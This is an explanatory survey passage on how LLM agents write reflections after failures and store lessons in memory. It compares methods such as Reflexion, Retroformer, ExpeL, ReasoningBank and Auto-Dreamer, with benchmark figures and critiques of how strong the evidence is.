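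*Retroformer* (Yao, Heinecke and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where the agent did almost everything right. The agent has to name the *Teen Titans* spinoff series that featured a certain actress's voice. It finds the video game mentioned in the question, then the actress, and then her roles. It answers "Teen Titans and Teen Titans Go!", but only the second is a spinoff. The reflection, written by an untrained model, recommends looking up the game first and then the actress, which the agent had just done. The model knew only that the attempt had failed, so it faulted the searches, which took up most of the trajectory, and missed the error in the final answer.

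A second trial doesn't show whether the diagnosis was right, because it usually differs from the first in many places at once. To find the faulty step by experiment, one would have to restore the environment to its state just before a suspect action, change that action, and continue from there. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, do something close to this to produce training data. They run nine models on the same tool-using tasks and pair successful attempts with failed ones. A model, helped by a program that checks outcomes, marks the first wrong step in the failed attempt. Software then restores the environment to the point before that step, and the agent continues with a piece of corrective advice. The researchers keep the new continuation only if it completes the task. A successful continuation is much stronger evidence for a diagnosis than a fluent explanation, but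 the method requires an environment that software can rewind, which excludes cases such as a real shop that has already taken an order.

### Notes that stop changing

Dixit and colleagues examined what happens when the diagnosis is wrong and the agent keeps it. They used the run logs released by Shinn and colleagues, in which gpt-3.5-turbo attempted 134 ALFWorld tasks with up to 15 trials each. The agent needed at least one reflection in 50 of those tasks.

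They first measured how often the agent wrote the same thing again. For a task with reflections M = {r₀, r₁, …, rₙ}, the Reflection Repetition Rate is

RRR = |{rᵢ : i ≥ 1 and sim(rᵢ, rⱼ) ≥ 0.85 for some j < i}| / (|M| − 1).

Here, sim measures how much two strings of text have in common, from 0 to 1. The numerator counts the reflections that nearly copy an earlier one, and the denominator counts all reflections after the first. If an agent writes six reflections and three of the last five are near-copies, the rate is 3/5, or 0.6. Dixit and colleagues call a memory *frozen* when the rate is 0.5 or more.

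By this standard, 16 of the 50 tasks had frozen memory. These took an average of 7.6 trials to solve, compared with 1.5 for the others, and the rank correlation between repetition and the number of trials was 0.81. Some correlation would appear even if every agent were equally prone to repetition, because each failure after the first gives an agent another chance to repeat itself.

Dixit and colleagues found that none of the 121 reflections in the 16 frozen tasks mentioned the object the task was about. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. In other tasks, it had the right destination but the wrong object. The prompt contained the correct instruction at the start of every trial. The researchers call this *memory confabulation*, meaning that the agent saves a false belief about its task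 and then repeatedly acts on it.

A count of exactly zero is a little suspicious. The researchers took the target objects from the names of the game files, not from the instructions in the logs. If the files and the logs were in different orders, good reflections would look like confabulations. The paper doesn't describe a check for this.

To find out whether the notes caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks for up to ten trials each, wiping the memory before every trial. The agent solved two tasks on the first trial and never solved the other 14. Both solved tasks involved examining an object under a lamp, and the old logs list 7 and 8 trials for them. The researchers conclude that memory did harm in those two tasks and that the other 14 were too hard for the model with or without it.

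Their own table makes this hard to accept. Its summary row lists the original agent as solving none of the 16 tasks, but the old logs' trial counts for those tasks range from 2 to 14. The counts add up to 121, the number of reflections, so each is evidently the number of failed trials after which the agent wrote a note. The agent was allowed 15 trials, so when it stopped after two or three notes, it must have succeeded. Twelve of the counts are nine or lower, so the agent with supposedly useless notes seems to have solved twelve of these tasks within ten trials, whereas the agent without notes later solved two.

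That would suggest that the notes helped, but the comparison is not fair in that direction either, because the model behind the name gpt-3.5-turbo may have changed between the runs. The researchers would have had to rerun the tasks with the old kind of memory as well, and the paper reports no such rerun for gpt-3.5-turbo. The only evidence for harm is therefore two tasks, each solved once.

The researchers applied the same analysis to logs from other benchmarks. WebShop had frozen memory in 55 of 67 tasks and HumanEval in 4 of 23, which fits their view that detailed feedback, such as the output of a unit test, keeps the agent from repeating its reflections. Such feedback does not always prevent repetition. In one of the four HumanEval cases, the agent wrote nearly the same diagnosis nine times without identifying which input made its program loop forever. HotPotQA does not belong in this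 comparison because neither of its numbers measures repetition. The paper's figure of 0.059 is the rate at which the agent corrected wrong answers from one trial to the next, and its "frozen" questions are the 46 that the agent never answered correctly.

### Repairing the notes from the log

Dixit and colleagues propose a fix that takes part of the diagnosis away from the model. A short program searches the trajectory for actions that got the reply "Nothing happens" and for repeated identical actions, then puts them in the reflection prompt along with the task's instruction. The prompt tells the model not to invent its own interpretation. It asks for one sentence on why each listed action failed, then a plan that names exact objects and places.

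With this prompt, 134 of 156 reflections mentioned the right object, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The agent solved 3 of the 16 tasks, one more than with no memory. In the additional task, it had kept returning to a search plan that didn't fit the room, and the list of failed actions seems to have led it to look for a different lamp.

The notes therefore changed a lot, but the results changed little. It is also unclear which part of the prompt improved the notes. The prompt repeats the instruction and demands exact names, and either could make a model mention a mug without the extracted failures. A newer model, GPT-4o-mini, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections with the original prompt but solved only two tasks. It also had new problems. In one task, it wrote its reflections as numbered lists and then entered lines of the list as commands, which the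 simulated house could not interpret.

For the four HumanEval problems, the program extracted the failing test and the type of error. The agent solved two problems before the change and two after it. Both later successes came on the first attempt, before the agent had written a reflection, so the change can't have caused them. The agent also failed one problem that it had solved before the change.

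A milder fix asks the model to quote the failed step from the trajectory before giving a cause and a plan. With this change, the agent solved the same two ALFWorld tasks that it solved without memory. The change seems to have stopped the notes from doing harm, but it didn't make the agent more capable.

### Bad criticism comes in several forms

The frozen ALFWorld notes were wrong in the same way each time, but in other cases models criticise the same piece of work differently each time. *Self-Contrast* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) had a model review its own answers to the GSM8K problems without an answer key. The model corrected 48 of its 317 wrong answers but changed 52 of its roughly 1,000 right answers to wrong ones, a net loss of four correct answers.

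They then had the model review each answer several times, and sorted the reviews by hand:

| Kind of feedback | Wrong answer stayed wrong (269) | Wrong answer corrected (48) | Right answer spoiled (52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the real error | 0.4% | 43.3% | 0% |
| Insists on a false error | 0.8% | 0% | 31.1% |
| Changes from one review to the next | 45.3% | 47.5% | 65.4% |
| Sees nothing to fix | 53.5% | 9.2% | 3.5% |

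When the model failed to correct an answer, it had almost never found the error. It had either approved the answer or given a different criticism each time. Nearly half of the successful corrections also came with inconsistent feedback, so some were probably luck.

To fix this, they have the model compare two different answers to the same question, list where they disagree, and use the list to check both. Two conflicting answers to a maths problem can't both be right, so a disagreement is evidence of an error even without an answer key. In a simple test with GPT-3.5, this raised GSM8K accuracy by 0.9 points, while ordinary self-review lowered it by 0.8. The effect is modest, and the method can't detect an error that the model makes every time.

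A model can also describe its mistake fluently and then make it again. Weatherhead and colleagues asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses puzzles with an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. One such puzzle asks the price of a ball that costs a dollar less than a bat when the two together cost $1.10. Copying a known puzzle counted as a failure. In 64 sessions, 59 of the 256 first attempts were valid. The models then explained each failure, wrote some advice, and tried again.

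The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%, but 85% of the 567 new attempts that also failed did so in the same way as the original. A few kinds of failure were very common and would often recur by chance. The researchers estimated the chance rate at about 75%, so the excess is roughly 11 points. They attribute much of the improvement to the extra attempt. Asking for a replacement without any reflection did about as well as two of the three kinds of advice, and a full explanation did somewhat better. Models marketed for their reasoning ability gained no more than the others.

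In one case, o4-mini wrongly reasoned that a well-known riddle about lily pads was not part of the test and submitted it. After reflecting, it justified the same choice and submitted the riddle again. The model lacked a fact that a list of existing puzzles would have supplied, and it could not learn that fact by reflecting on the rule against copying.

Reflection may work better in maths. *SRPO* (2026), which trains a model to reflect on competition problems, had GPT-4 rate 500 of the model's reflections for helpfulness. Two thirds scored at least 4 out of 5. Success on the next attempt improved by an average of 34% after the highest-rated reflections and 5% after the lowest-rated. The low scores mostly went to reflections on problems where the model lacked basic knowledge, so the problems themselves may explain part of the difference. A problem that the model nearly solved is easier to diagnose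 and fix.

### Training the writer

If a model without special training is bad at diagnosis, training may help. Yao and colleagues train a separate writer and leave the agent alone. In Retroformer, the agent is GPT-3 or GPT-4, whose weights outsiders can't change, and the writer is an open model with seven billion parameters. Each reflection earns a rating equal to the change in score that follows it:

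rating = Gᵢ₊₁ − Gᵢ,

where Gᵢ is the score of the trial that the reflection is about and Gᵢ₊₁ the score of the next. Reinforcement learning then makes highly rated kinds of reflection more likely. For HotPotQA, the score gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the right one, so the rating carries more information than a pass or fail.

The agent runs at a low temperature, and Yao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the change in score to the reflection. Some of it is luck, since attempts differ even at temperature 0. Luck should average out over many examples because it favours good and bad reflections alike, but it makes each rating noisy. These are the success rates with GPT-3 as the agent:

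| | HotPotQA | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 34% | 62.7% | 33% |
| Reflexion, one retry | 42% | 76.9% | 35% |
| Retroformer, one retry | 48% | 97.8% | 34% |
| Reflexion, four retries | 50% | 84.3% | 35% |
| Retroformer, four retries | 54% | 100% | 36% |

On ALFWorld the difference is large, and most of it appears on the first retry. The trained writer learned from other tasks in the same simulated house, so it may have learned how the house works as well as how to diagnose failures. On HotPotQA its lead after four retries was four questions out of 100. On WebShop it helped as little as Reflexion's writer did, which supports the view that a failed search there leaves nothing useful to write down. The experiment doesn't include a retry without memory, so we can't tell how much of either method's gain comes from simply having a second attempt.

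Even after training, the diagnoses could be partly wrong. In the *Teen Titans* case, the trained writer correctly pointed the agent back to the spinoff series. But it also wrote that the agent had failed to find the series, when the agent had found it and added a second title.

*Re-ReST* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses reflection only during training. Its reflector takes a failed attempt and the feedback on it, and writes a corrected attempt instead of a lesson. The reflector learns from pairs of attempts by the same agent at the same task, one failed and one successful. Software checks each corrected attempt, and those that succeed become training examples for the agent. After training, the agent works without the reflector, notes or a second trial.

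On ALFWorld, a small Llama-2 model solved 8.9% of the tasks before training, 37.3% after training on its own successes, and 51.4% when the training data also included the reflector's corrections. The corrections helped most there because the untrained agent rarely succeeded, which left it few successes to learn from. On HotPotQA, the score was 27.6% without a reflector, 28.8% with an untrained one, and 29.6% with a trained one. Sampling up to six attempts per question from the agent did not make up for the lack of a reflector.

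Dou and colleagues also tried the reflector at test time without an answer key. They took three answers from the agent, had the reflector revise each one, and held a majority vote over all six. This scored 32.0%, against 30.8% for a vote over six ordinary answers. With an answer key to decide which answers needed revising, the score was 36.8%. On 500 questions, the reflector added about six correct answers, and the key added about 24 more.

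In *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a single model learns both to act and to reflect. After each attempt, it writes a lesson, estimates how much of the task it completed, and predicts whether it succeeded. It earns a bonus when its estimate exceeds the best average success rate so far on that task, so an agent that finds the right product but fails to buy it still learns something from the attempt. This addresses the problem of having only one success-or-failure label per attempt, though the model is judging its own progress. In one version, the model also sees an earlier attempt with the opposite outcome for comparison.

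In another version, the model earns a reward for correctly predicting success or failure. The lesson earns nothing directly, but training reinforces it whenever the prediction beside it is correct. The formula also multiplies this reward by the task reward. If a failed attempt earns zero, a model that correctly recognises its failure also earns zero, so training does not reinforce the skill that a reflection writer most needs.

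With a seven-billion-parameter model, the two versions of RetroAgent solved 78.9% and 82.3% of WebShop tasks. The same reinforcement learning without reflection solved 66.9%, and Reflexion, which involves no training, solved 28.8%. Most of the gap between Reflexion and RetroAgent therefore comes from training the agent. The rest comes from RetroAgent's additions, and the lessons are only one of them.

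### Choices for a builder

The easiest step is to give the model writing the lesson whatever the software has recorded. Copying the failing test or rejected command into the prompt takes a few lines of code. A verdict without guidance can do harm. *MARDoc* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about long documents, with a second model that checks its reasoning and tells it what to look for next. When the researchers removed only the instructions, accuracy fell on answerable questions and rose on unanswerable ones. They suggest that without guidance the agent became too ready to declare a question unanswerable. Accuracy improved for up to three rounds of checking and fell slightly at the fourth, so two or three rounds is a sensible starting limit.

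Where there is no test, rule or answer key, the builder has to decide whether the model should reflect. Yang proposes sampling several answers first. If they agree, reflection is unlikely to help much and may replace a right answer with a wrong one. If they disagree and the question is hard, reflection is worth trying, and comparing the conflicting answers is probably better than criticising one of them. This rule can fail because a model may give the same wrong answer repeatedly, as GPT-3 did on the HotPotQA questions it kept failing. Yang also had GPT-4 estimate how many of the sampled answers were correct, with poor results.

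It also makes sense to track how often notes repeat. Software can compute this rate during a run from the notes' text alone and wipe the memory when the rate passes a threshold. There is little evidence that wiping helps, but the notes it would remove are near-copies of ones that have already failed, so little would be lost.

Training a separate model to write the lessons is attractive when the builder can't change the agent's weights and has many tasks in one environment with a reliable score. Retroformer's results suggest that this helps most where failures are repetitive, as on ALFWorld. With only a handful of tasks, or a score from a model judge, the writer could easily learn to produce lessons that happened to come before a lucky retry or a lenient score.

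A builder who can change the agent's weights may do better to train it to recover from mistakes. In Dong and colleagues' comparison on five sets of tool-using tasks, an eight-billion-parameter model scored 40.2 on average without training, 44.7 with Reflexion and 58.6 after Agent-Reflex training. Another training method, which used a wide variety of environments but didn't specifically teach reflection, reached 53.6, so reflection accounts for at most part of the gain. A trained agent also doesn't need to write and reread notes. But written notes are the only option for a closed model, and a developer can find and delete a note that turns out to be false.

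## Storing lessons and choosing which ones to show

Reflexion discards its notes when a task ends, which makes sense for a note such as "the desk lamp is on desk 1". A lesson meant to help with other tasks has to leave out details specific to the original task, and a system with many lessons has to choose which ones to include in a limited prompt. Luo and colleagues describe agent memory as moving through three stages. The earliest systems store trajectories unchanged. In the second stage, a model corrects or criticises a single trajectory, as in Reflexion. In the third, which they call experience, a model reads a group of similar trajectories and writes a few rules that are much shorter than the trajectories combined. ExpeL, which appeared five months after Reflexion, is an early example of the third stage.

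### A rule list that a model edits

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compares its agent to a student who practises for an exam and then sits it once. The agent first works through a set of training tasks with Reflexion, retrying the ones it fails, and the software saves every trajectory. GPT-4 then reads the trajectories in small batches, each containing either a failed and a successful attempt at the same task or several successes at different tasks.

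With each batch, GPT-4 also sees the current list of rules and may make up to four changes. It can add a rule, edit one, upvote one that the batch supports, or downvote one that contradicts the batch or repeats another rule. A new rule starts with a score of 2. An edit or an upvote adds 1, a downvote subtracts 1, and the software deletes any rule whose score reaches 0.

At test time, ExpeL's prompt contains the whole rule list and a few successful trajectories from the training tasks most similar to the new one. The agent gets only one attempt at each test task. With GPT-3.5 as the agent, ExpeL succeeded on 59% of ALFWorld tasks and 39% of HotPotQA tasks, against 40% and 28% for a ReAct agent with fixed examples. Reflexion needed three retries to reach 54% on ALFWorld and 40% on HotPotQA. The comparison slightly favors ExpeL, which had already used its retries on the training tasks, but retrying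 during training is worthwhile when the real tasks allow only one attempt.

Some rules also helped on a different benchmark. GPT-4 adapted the HotPotQA rules to FEVER, where the agent checks factual claims against Wikipedia. Success rose from 63% to 70% when GPT-4 saw a few FEVER examples while adapting the rules, and to 65% when it did not. Both benchmarks use the same search tool, so this tests transfer only between fairly similar tasks.

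### Finding the most similar task

Similarity retrieval relies on an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector. Its training makes texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The software embeds each stored task once and saves the result. When a new task arrives, the software embeds it too and compares its vector q with each stored vector v by cosine similarity:

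cos(q, v) = (q · v) / (|q| |v|),

where q · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and |q| is the square root of the sum of the squares of q's entries. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The software sorts the stored tasks by this number and keeps the top k. ExpeL ranks by q · v alone, which gives the same order when all the vectors have the same length.

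Suppose an agent works at the help desk of an online shop and receives the request "Cancel my order for the blue kettle". Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but let this one be q = (2, 2, 1), which has length 3. The store holds two earlier tasks, whose vectors both have length 5:

| Stored task | Vector | Similarity to the new task | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cancel my order for the red kettle" | (3, 4, 0) | 14/15 ≈ 0.93 | Press Cancel on the order page. The refund is automatic. |
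| "Stop the garden chairs, they're already on the van" | (0, 3, 4) | 10/15 ≈ 0.67 | Cancel does nothing once an order has left the warehouse. Ask the courier to return it. |

With k = 1, the agent sees only the first lesson, so it presses Cancel and promises a refund. This is wrong because the blue kettle left the warehouse this morning. A better embedding model would not have helped, because the right lesson depends on whether the kettle has shipped, and that information is on the order page, not in the request. With k = 2, the agent would have seen both lessons and could have chosen after opening the order. In a store with thousands of tasks, though, the second result would probably be a lesson from another kettle order instead of the one the agent needs.

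Retrieval by similarity can still work much better than having no memory. When Zhao and colleagues gave their ALFWorld agent randomly chosen successful trajectories instead of similar ones, its success rate fell from 59% to 42.5%, barely above the 40% of the agent without memory. The method suits ALFWorld because tasks of the same kind, such as heating an egg and heating a potato, take almost the same actions, and the agent can tell the kind of task from the request.

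### Adding lessons after every task

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses no training tasks. The store starts empty and grows as tasks arrive. Before each attempt, the software finds the most similar past task and copies its lessons into the prompt, and the agent must state at each step whether it will use them. Afterwards, the same model judges from the trajectory, without an answer key, whether the attempt succeeded, and writes up to three lessons. These explain why a successful approach worked, or look for the cause of a failure and a way to prevent it.

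Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation, and should not be tied to a particular website or query. The software adds new lessons to the store, along with the task and its trajectory, and never merges or deletes anything.

In one example, the agent has to find the date of a customer's first purchase. Without memory, it looks only at a table of recent orders and reports the wrong date. With a lesson from an earlier task, it opens the full order history and finds the right one.

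Ouyang and colleagues compared an agent using the method with the same agent without memory on 684 WebArena tasks. The success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because all three models improved, the gains are unlikely to be luck. But many WebArena tasks share a template, so the most similar past task was probably often a near copy of the current one.

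On SWE-Bench-Verified, where near copies should be rarer, the gains were 4.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both gains are smaller than the 5.4-point range that Bjarnason and colleagues found when they ran the same coding agent ten times.

The model often misjudged its own attempts, matching the benchmark's verdicts only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. Ouyang and colleagues simulated less and more accurate judges and found similar success rates for any accuracy between 70% and 90%. This may be because a lesson like "check the full order history" is good advice whether the model thinks it comes from a success or a failure.

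### One sheet, rewritten with each question

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, keep one document instead of a collection of entries. In the simpler version, the model answers question xᵢ with the current sheet Mᵢ in its prompt. A second call to the same model, the curator, then writes a new sheet from the old sheet, the question and the answer:

yᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ), Mᵢ₊₁ = Cur(Mᵢ, xᵢ, yᵢ).

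The curator has no answer key, so it has to judge whether the answer contains anything worth keeping. In the other version, the software retrieves the three most similar past questions with the model's answers. The curator uses these to rewrite the sheet before the model answers.

The largest gain was on the Game of 24, a puzzle where the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. GPT-4o solved 10% of the puzzles with a plain prompt and 99% with the retrieval version. Early on, it wrote a Python program that tries possible combinations. The curator saved the program, and GPT-4o reused it on later puzzles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without code and improved only from 12% to 14%. GPT-4o's gain came from keeping one successful method and didn't depend on understanding its failures.

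Suzgun and colleagues also tested an important baseline, in which the model gets the same instructions but the sheet is always empty. The instructions include advice on solving problems step by step and on writing and running code. These are the results on 133 questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students:

| Model | Plain prompt | Instructions, empty sheet | Instructions and sheet |
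|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.7% | 30.1% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.8% | 24.1% | 24.8% |

About two thirds of Claude's gain and nearly all of GPT-4o's came from the instructions. But in the Game of 24, GPT-4o reached only 19% with the empty sheet, so most of its gain there came from the saved program. The sheet could also lower scores. On a set of multiple-choice engineering questions, GPT-4o scored 53.2% with the plain prompt, 51.6% with the empty sheet, and 44.0% with the simpler version of the method.

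### Small additions by a separate curator

To rewrite the whole sheet, the model has to retype everything it wants to keep. Suzgun and colleagues noticed that it sometimes wrote only that the earlier content was preserved, and so lost that content. ACE, a method introduced in *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), can avoid this. One language model call, the reflector, reads the trajectory and works out what the agent should learn from it. Another, the curator, turns this into small entries and adds them to a list called a playbook. As long as the curator only adds, updates can't damage older entries.

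The ACE scores below come from *Daedalus* (Edy, Conti and colleagues, 2026), not the ACE paper. Edy and colleagues rebuilt several memory methods to compare them with their own. Their version of ACE had no information about which attempts had succeeded, and its curator could only add entries. They tested the methods on AppWorld, where the agent writes code to operate simulated phone apps; the retail part of τ²-bench, where it serves customers; and AutomationBench, where it handles business software. The agent was GPT-5.4-mini on the first two benchmarks and GPT-5.6 Luna on the third.

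| Method | AppWorld | τ²-bench | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.3% | 57.5% | 31.7% |
| ReasoningBank | 48.0% | 64.0% | 19.1% |
| ExpeL | 59.0% | 67.0% | 42.6% |
| ACE | 60.5% | 70.5% | 26.3% |
| Daedalus, no training tasks | 60.2% | 67.5% | 36.0% |
| Daedalus, with training tasks | 60.8% | 70.0% | 40.0% |

ACE did as well as any method on the first two benchmarks but worse than using no memory on the third, where it had only 30 training tasks to learn from. ExpeL, the oldest method here, did best on AutomationBench and came close to the best on the others. ReasoningBank scored low partly because Edy and colleagues froze its store before testing, whereas Ouyang and colleagues let it grow.

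Each score is the average of five test runs that all used the same store. A second store built from the same tasks could have been better or worse, and the experiment doesn't show by how much. Small differences in the table are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

Fixed rules for curating may also be a limitation. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method in which an agent revises the curating procedure itself. The resulting contexts range from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task. The paper reports higher accuracy than ACE on the training tasks with 4.8 times fewer attempts.

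### Instructions for a lesson writer in 2026

Daedalus doesn't need existing tasks, because a model explores the environment, invents a task and writes down the conditions for success. A smaller model, the solver, attempts the task, and a judge model checks the trajectory against the conditions. After a failure, an extractor model writes a list of lessons, and the solver starts again with the list in its prompt. The extractor revises the list after each further failure.

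The software accepts the list only if the solver then succeeds three times in a row, and it stops after eight failures. If a task proves too easy or too hard, the first model adjusts it. At the end, a model merges the accepted lists into one store, and the agent sees the whole store at the start of every new task.

In ALFWorld, Reflexion prompted the model to write a new plan with specific actions. Edy and colleagues instead ask the extractor for lessons that read more like a company handbook. Each lesson must fit on one line and follow a fixed pattern that gives a situation, what to do in it, and why. It may not contain names, addresses or any value that the agent has to work out during the task. The extractor should copy correct lessons unchanged, rewrite those that need refining, drop those that the latest attempt disproved, and add new ones.

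The instructions also list failures that produce no error message, such as acting before reading the message that prompted the request, finding the answer but never submitting it, or fetching far more records than needed. For τ²-bench, the extractor also looks for shop policies that the agent broke. For AutomationBench, the extractor should avoid recipes for a single program, since the next task may involve a different one, and record lessons such as which documents to read first and which source to trust when two disagree.

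Edy and colleagues deliberately don't give the extractor the condition the agent missed, so that the lessons offer general guidance and not a fix for one task. The drawback is that the extractor has the same credit assignment problem as Reflexion's writer.

In one session, the solver had to assign a user to every unfinished task in her shared projects. It first failed after struggling with the commands, and the extractor wrote down how to use them. On the second attempt, it opened one project, assigned its 12 tasks and stopped. The extractor then added that the agent can recognise shared projects by their list of collaborators and should check all of them before declaring the work complete. On the third attempt, the solver found a second shared project and assigned 27 tasks. It succeeded twice more, so the software accepted the list of lessons.

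Three successes in a row are weaker evidence for a lesson than they seem, because the solver can often succeed three times without it. Edy and colleagues later ran the solver three times on each of the 81 accepted tasks, with and without the accepted lessons. The lessons raised its success rate from 66.7% to 77.0% of attempts, and the share of tasks on which it passed all three attempts from 40.7% to 55.6%.

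Daedalus's repeated attempts also take a lot of compute. It used 1,225 solver attempts to build its AppWorld store, while ACE used 90. ACE reached almost the same score, but it had real training tasks to learn from.

### Training a model to tidy the store

In the systems above, prompts tell a model how to add or merge lessons. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Dreamer*, train a model to do the merging. A separate writer adds entries after every task, without looking at what is already in the store. Every eight or ten tasks, the trained model, called the consolidator, goes over part of the store. This part, R, consists of the new entries and any older ones that the agent retrieved in the meantime. The consolidator can reread the trajectories behind the entries. It then writes a replacement set S, and the store B becomes

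B* = (B \ R) ∪ S.

Everything in R disappears unless the consolidator writes it again. In ExpeL, by contrast, a rule stays until the model edits it or votes it out.

The reward for a replacement set has two parts:

r = U(S) + α(U(S) − E[U(S′)]).

U(S) is the average score of a fixed agent on practice tasks when S is its entire store, and S′ is S with some entries removed at random. The second part is large if the agent does worse without the removed entries, close to zero if other entries contain the same information, and negative if the agent does better without them. α sets the weight of this part. The training therefore favours short stores in which most entries improve the agent's score.

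Ye and colleagues trained the consolidator only on ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science experiments, and then tested it on three benchmarks. The store started empty and grew during each test.

| Method | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 28.7% | 30.8% | 44.6% |
| Best earlier method tested | 34.1% | 58.4% | 52.0% |
| Auto-Dreamer before training | 31.4% | 59.2% | 46.6% |
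| Auto-Dreamer | 41.1% | 60.2% | 52.3% |

Auto-Dreamer's clearest gain was on ScienceWorld, where its store was also one-twelfth the size of the best earlier method's. On WebArena, it performed about the same as two earlier methods. On ALFWorld, an untrained consolidator did almost as well as the trained one, so periodically rewriting the store accounts for most of the gain there.

The agent did worse on one type of ALFWorld task after the consolidator was trained. The untrained consolidator tended to keep notes on where objects were. In one case, where the agent had to examine an alarm clock under a desk lamp, the trained consolidator had replaced these notes with general entries, including a step-by-step process for examining an object, and the agent kept searching the wrong desk. In Reflexion's mug example, too, the useful part of the note was the lamp's location, which is the kind of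 fact that overly general advice can leave out.

### Showing the whole store or a selection

For a small store, showing everything seems to be best. After merging, Edy and colleagues' AppWorld store had 65 lessons and took up about 3,100 tokens. They tried several ways of showing it:

| What the agent saw | Success on AppWorld |
|---|---|
| No lessons | 44.3% |
| Five random lessons at each step | 51.7% |
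| Five lessons chosen by keywords at each step | 52.0% |
| Five lessons chosen by embedding at each step | 54.3% |
| All 65 lessons at the start | 60.2% |

The three ways of choosing five lessons did not differ significantly. Edy and colleagues suggest that a useful lesson often doesn't resemble the agent's current step in meaning, as in the kettle example. The result seems to conflict with the one from ALFWorld, where similar examples were far better than random ones. The results probably differ because Zhao and colleagues retrieved complete solutions, which help only with tasks of the same kind, while many of the 65 lessons apply to almost any task in AppWorld.

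How long a lesson stays in the prompt also matters. Success was 54.3% when the five retrieved lessons stayed there and 48.5% when the software removed them after one step.

Large stores make retrieval necessary. In Ye and colleagues' ScienceWorld test, ReasoningBank's store grew to about 155,000 tokens, which would be expensive to send with every call. Long prompts can also distract the model. On 30 AIME questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 50.0% with its cheatsheet and 26.7% with all its previous questions and answers in the prompt. Even a few extra lessons can lower the score. Ouyang and colleagues got 49.7% on the WebArena shopping tasks with lessons from one past task and 44.4% with lessons from four, though both beat the 39.0% without memory.

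### Appending or rewriting

Appending lessons takes little compute and loses nothing, but the store fills up with duplicates and contradictions. Ye and colleagues give an example in which the agent has to find the longest-lived animal in a room. The answer was the crocodile in one stored entry and the sea turtle in another. A third entry had a badly worded instruction about an elephant, which the agent turned into an invalid command and repeated 16 times. The consolidator replaced the entries with advice to compare the animals present, and the agent succeeded in three steps.

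Merging lessons can raise scores substantially. In Edy and colleagues' experiment, the agent scored 49.5% with all the accepted lessons as the extractor had written them and 60.2% with the merged version. Removing duplicates alone hardly helped, so the gain must have come from shorter and clearer wording or from combining related lessons.

Merging gets harder as the store grows. When Edy and colleagues extended their run from 90 to 140 sessions, success fell from 60.2% to 53.7%. Most of the loss was in a few kinds of task. On tasks involving the friend list in a payment app, success dropped from 69.3% to 36.0%, below the 42.7% the agent achieved without lessons. The merge had narrowed a rule about listing everything, so the agent read only one page of friends. Merging in several smaller steps didn't recover the loss, and repeated rewriting can do further damage. Keeping the original lessons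 is a sensible precaution, since a developer can go back to them after a bad merge.

### Keeping the trajectory, the lesson or both

Zhao and colleagues tested rules and retrieved trajectories separately. On HotPotQA, the agent scored 36% with only the rules and 31% with only the trajectories. On ALFWorld, it scored 50% with only the rules and 55% with only the trajectories. They suggest that HotPotQA requires general guidance on analysing search results, while ALFWorld depends on exact sequences of actions, which an agent can copy from an example. The agent scored highest on each benchmark when it used both.

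Lessons seem to work better than trajectories on websites. Ouyang and colleagues compared ReasoningBank with Synapse, an earlier method that puts past trajectories in the prompt, using the same retrieval for both. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReasoningBank solved 48.8% of the WebArena tasks and Synapse solved 42.1%. Synapse also used about 10% more tokens per task.

A system can store more than it shows the model. ReasoningBank shows only the lessons but also saves the trajectories. Before rewriting entries, Auto-Dreamer's consolidator checks them against saved trajectories. Without the trajectory, nobody can tell whether a lesson describes something that happened. Saving it takes only disk space, so there is little reason to delete it unless it contains private data.

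### Building the store beforehand or as tasks arrive

A store that a developer builds in advance is the same for every user, and the developer can read and correct it before release. It also helps from the first task. ExpeL seems to depend on having such a store. In Ye and colleagues' tests on ALFWorld, ExpeL scored 70.1% with a store built in advance, against 24.5% without memory. When the store started empty and grew during the test, ExpeL scored 33.6%, against 30.8% without memory. The two tests used different tasks, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

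A store that grows with use needs no training tasks and can adapt when the environment changes. But the earliest tasks get no help, and each update must finish before the next task can use it, which is awkward for a service that handles many requests at once. The order of tasks matters too. GPT-4o's success in the Game of 24 depended on finding its program early, and Suzgun and colleagues suggest putting simple, typical problems first, which a developer can do in a test but not with real users.

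The main obstacle to building in advance is finding suitable practice tasks and a reliable way to score them. Daedalus invents both, and its first five sessions on AppWorld produced more than half of the gain it reached after 90. The full run cost about $110, which is modest for an agent that many people will use but hard to justify for one that will do a few dozen tasks.

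## Lessons from failures, lessons from successes, and lessons that do harm

Reflexion writes notes only after failures, while many later methods also store lessons from successes. A failure can show where the agent's usual approach goes wrong, whereas a success mostly confirms what the agent already does. But the model often misdiagnoses a failure, and the resulting lesson can make the agent fail at tasks it would otherwise have solved.

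### What each kind of lesson changes

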